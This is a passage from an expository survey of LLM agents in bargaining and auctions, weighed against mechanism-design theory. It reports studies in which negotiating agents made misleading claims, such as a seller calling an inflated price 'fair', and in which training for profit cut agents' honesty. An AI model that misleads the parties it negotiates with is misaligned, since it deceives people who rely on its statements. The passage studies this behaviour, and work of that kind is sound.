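These averages don't show how often the agents lied, since a score near 1 could come from consistent half-truths or from a mixture of lies and silence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that outright lies were rare and misleading claims were common. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". When each agent knew only its own valuation, most agents were slightly sceptical of the other agent's claims.

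Misleading the other side did not win the informed agents the larger share. Theory predicts that they will take most of the gain, but in all five models the uninformed agents did. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents gave way to the other side's ambitious opening offers and made claims that were not credible enough to move the price. It is harder to tell whether a more honest agent would have earned less. The five models earned almost the same on average, but this was bound to happen because a model that bargains with itself and nearly always reaches a deal gets an average share of about half, however much it misleads.

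Training for profit changed this behaviour. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own share of the gain when bargaining against an untrained copy. Training an informed buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training an informed seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price exceeded what the good was worth to the buyer. When they trained a single model to play both roles, the agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the available gain. The same kind of training should favour honest reports under Groves payments, because no other report earns more, but the experiment did not test this.

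The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. This is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because the sellers' and buyers' valuation ranges never overlapped. For rice, sellers' valuations lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers' between $2.10 and $3.00, so every trade could have happened at a fixed price of $2.10.

### Delay, disclosure and bad contracts

For *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller with a cost of 30 per unit negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who could resell each unit for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Here too, trade was always worthwhile, and in their benchmark equilibrium private information causes almost no loss except some delay.

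In the main experiment's 2,160 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the first-best gains. They took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. Under the discount factors Liang and Xu gave the agents, this delay and other losses left only 66% of the first-best gains. But a round between two programs takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test.

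The buyers often revealed their private information. According to Liang and Xu's classification of the agents' turns, low-demand buyers tried to signal their low demand in 65% of their turns on average, while high-demand buyers posed as low-demand buyers in only 14%. High-demand buyers could gain from posing, since a seller who knows that demand is high can ask for more. But they posed least often when they were impatient, which is when, in theory, they should have posed most often.

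Some agents also accepted contracts with a negative expected profit, which they had been instructed to refuse. Liang and Xu attribute most of these cases to buyers who miscalculated their revenue. When each model negotiated with itself, this kind of mistake occurred in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's and none of the three flagship models'. When the flagship models negotiated with one another, it occurred in 3 of 1,440 negotiations, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all their commercial models in these experiments, so the results are better evidence of how agents can fail than of how often current ones do.

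Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before a weaker agent may accept it. The timing of this check would matter for some of the mechanisms in earlier sections. Under the AGV payments, for example, a buyer may owe money even without a trade. A check on each payment would block such a charge, but a check on the average gain at signing would approve the contract.

None of the four studies with results above, two on bargaining and two on auctions, tests AGV payments, bets on correlated types or the dissolution of a partnership. An agent that bids well in second-price auctions might not handle these well. In a second-price auction, honest bidding is best whatever the others do, but an agent in an AGV mechanism also has to judge whether the other party will be honest and whether the prior is right.

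### Whose valuation the agent reports

In these experiments, the researchers tell each agent exactly what the good is worth to it. The prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study that includes a double auction, gives the buyer a value and forbids any bid above it. A real principal may never have assigned the good a numerical value. Aldridge argues that agents can report with little effort how much weight their principals give to a few features, but not a full ranking of the alternatives. If an agent misjudges its principal's valuation, reporting the mistaken estimate honestly causes the same loss as lying by the same amount.

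Instructions unrelated to the good's value can also change an agent's report. In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is best regardless of one's attitude to risk. Yet when Zhu and colleagues told the older models to be risk-averse, the models bid even further below their values, and when they told Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek risk, it bid an average of $8.40 above its value. A principal might therefore get worse bids just by describing itself as cautious.

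*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and argues that VCG cannot make language models truthful, because a model whose preferences depend on its prompt has no single true valuation to report. That objection applies to a model acting for itself. When an agent acts for a company, the payments go to the company, whose valuation does not change with the wording of a prompt. The company still does best by reporting honestly, and the difficulty is getting its agent to do so.

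The experiments offer only indirect evidence about confidentiality. The honesty scores in *Used Car Salesbots?* suggest that agents seldom volunteer their true limits, but the other side made no systematic attempt to extract them. An agent's offers can also reveal private information. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, buyers who moved first asked for 78 units on average if demand was high and 42 if it was low, so a seller could usually infer the type from the first offer. These buyers also reveal their type in equilibrium, so this was not necessarily a mistake. Written reasoning could leak information too. When a plan in Zhu and colleagues' auctions mentioned an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so anyone who could read the plan would know the bid. Such a leak could disrupt the AGV mechanism, but it would do little harm under Groves payments if the other party still reports honestly.

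### Cheaper bargaining and private information

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, parties would reach an efficient agreement whoever held the legal rights at the start. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues allude to him in the title of their 2025 chapter on markets with AI agents, *The Coasean Singularity?*. Agents that search, negotiate and draft contracts cheaply could bring markets closer to Coase's assumption. Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, though, some beneficial trades fail even when bargaining costs nothing, because each party has private information.

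The uniform example shows the difference. Suppose that completing a sale costs k in staff time. The best voluntary, unsubsidised rule then allows a sale only if b − s is at least (1 + 3k)/4, and the gains net of this cost are

(9/64)(1 − k)³, compared with a first best of (1/6)(1 − k)³.

If agents reduce k from 0.1 to zero, the attainable gains rise by 37%, from 0.103 to 0.141, but the parties still obtain 84% of the first best.

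Aldridge's September 2026 survey of how trading rules have changed reaches a similar conclusion about markets in general. New technology has repeatedly shifted the inefficiency implied by the impossibility results from one place to another without removing it. For example, exchanges can clear orders in batches so that traders gain nothing by being microseconds faster, but prices then take longer to reflect new information. Aldridge also observes that AI agents now have standard protocols for using tools, paying and proving their identity, but none for deciding who should get a scarce good.

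Cheap bargaining can still help indirectly by making more elaborate contracts worth negotiating. For example, one contract could link many goods with independent valuations, and far fewer buyers would refuse it than would refuse a contract for one good. For small purchases, drawing up such a contract by hand might cost more than it gains, but agents could do it routinely.
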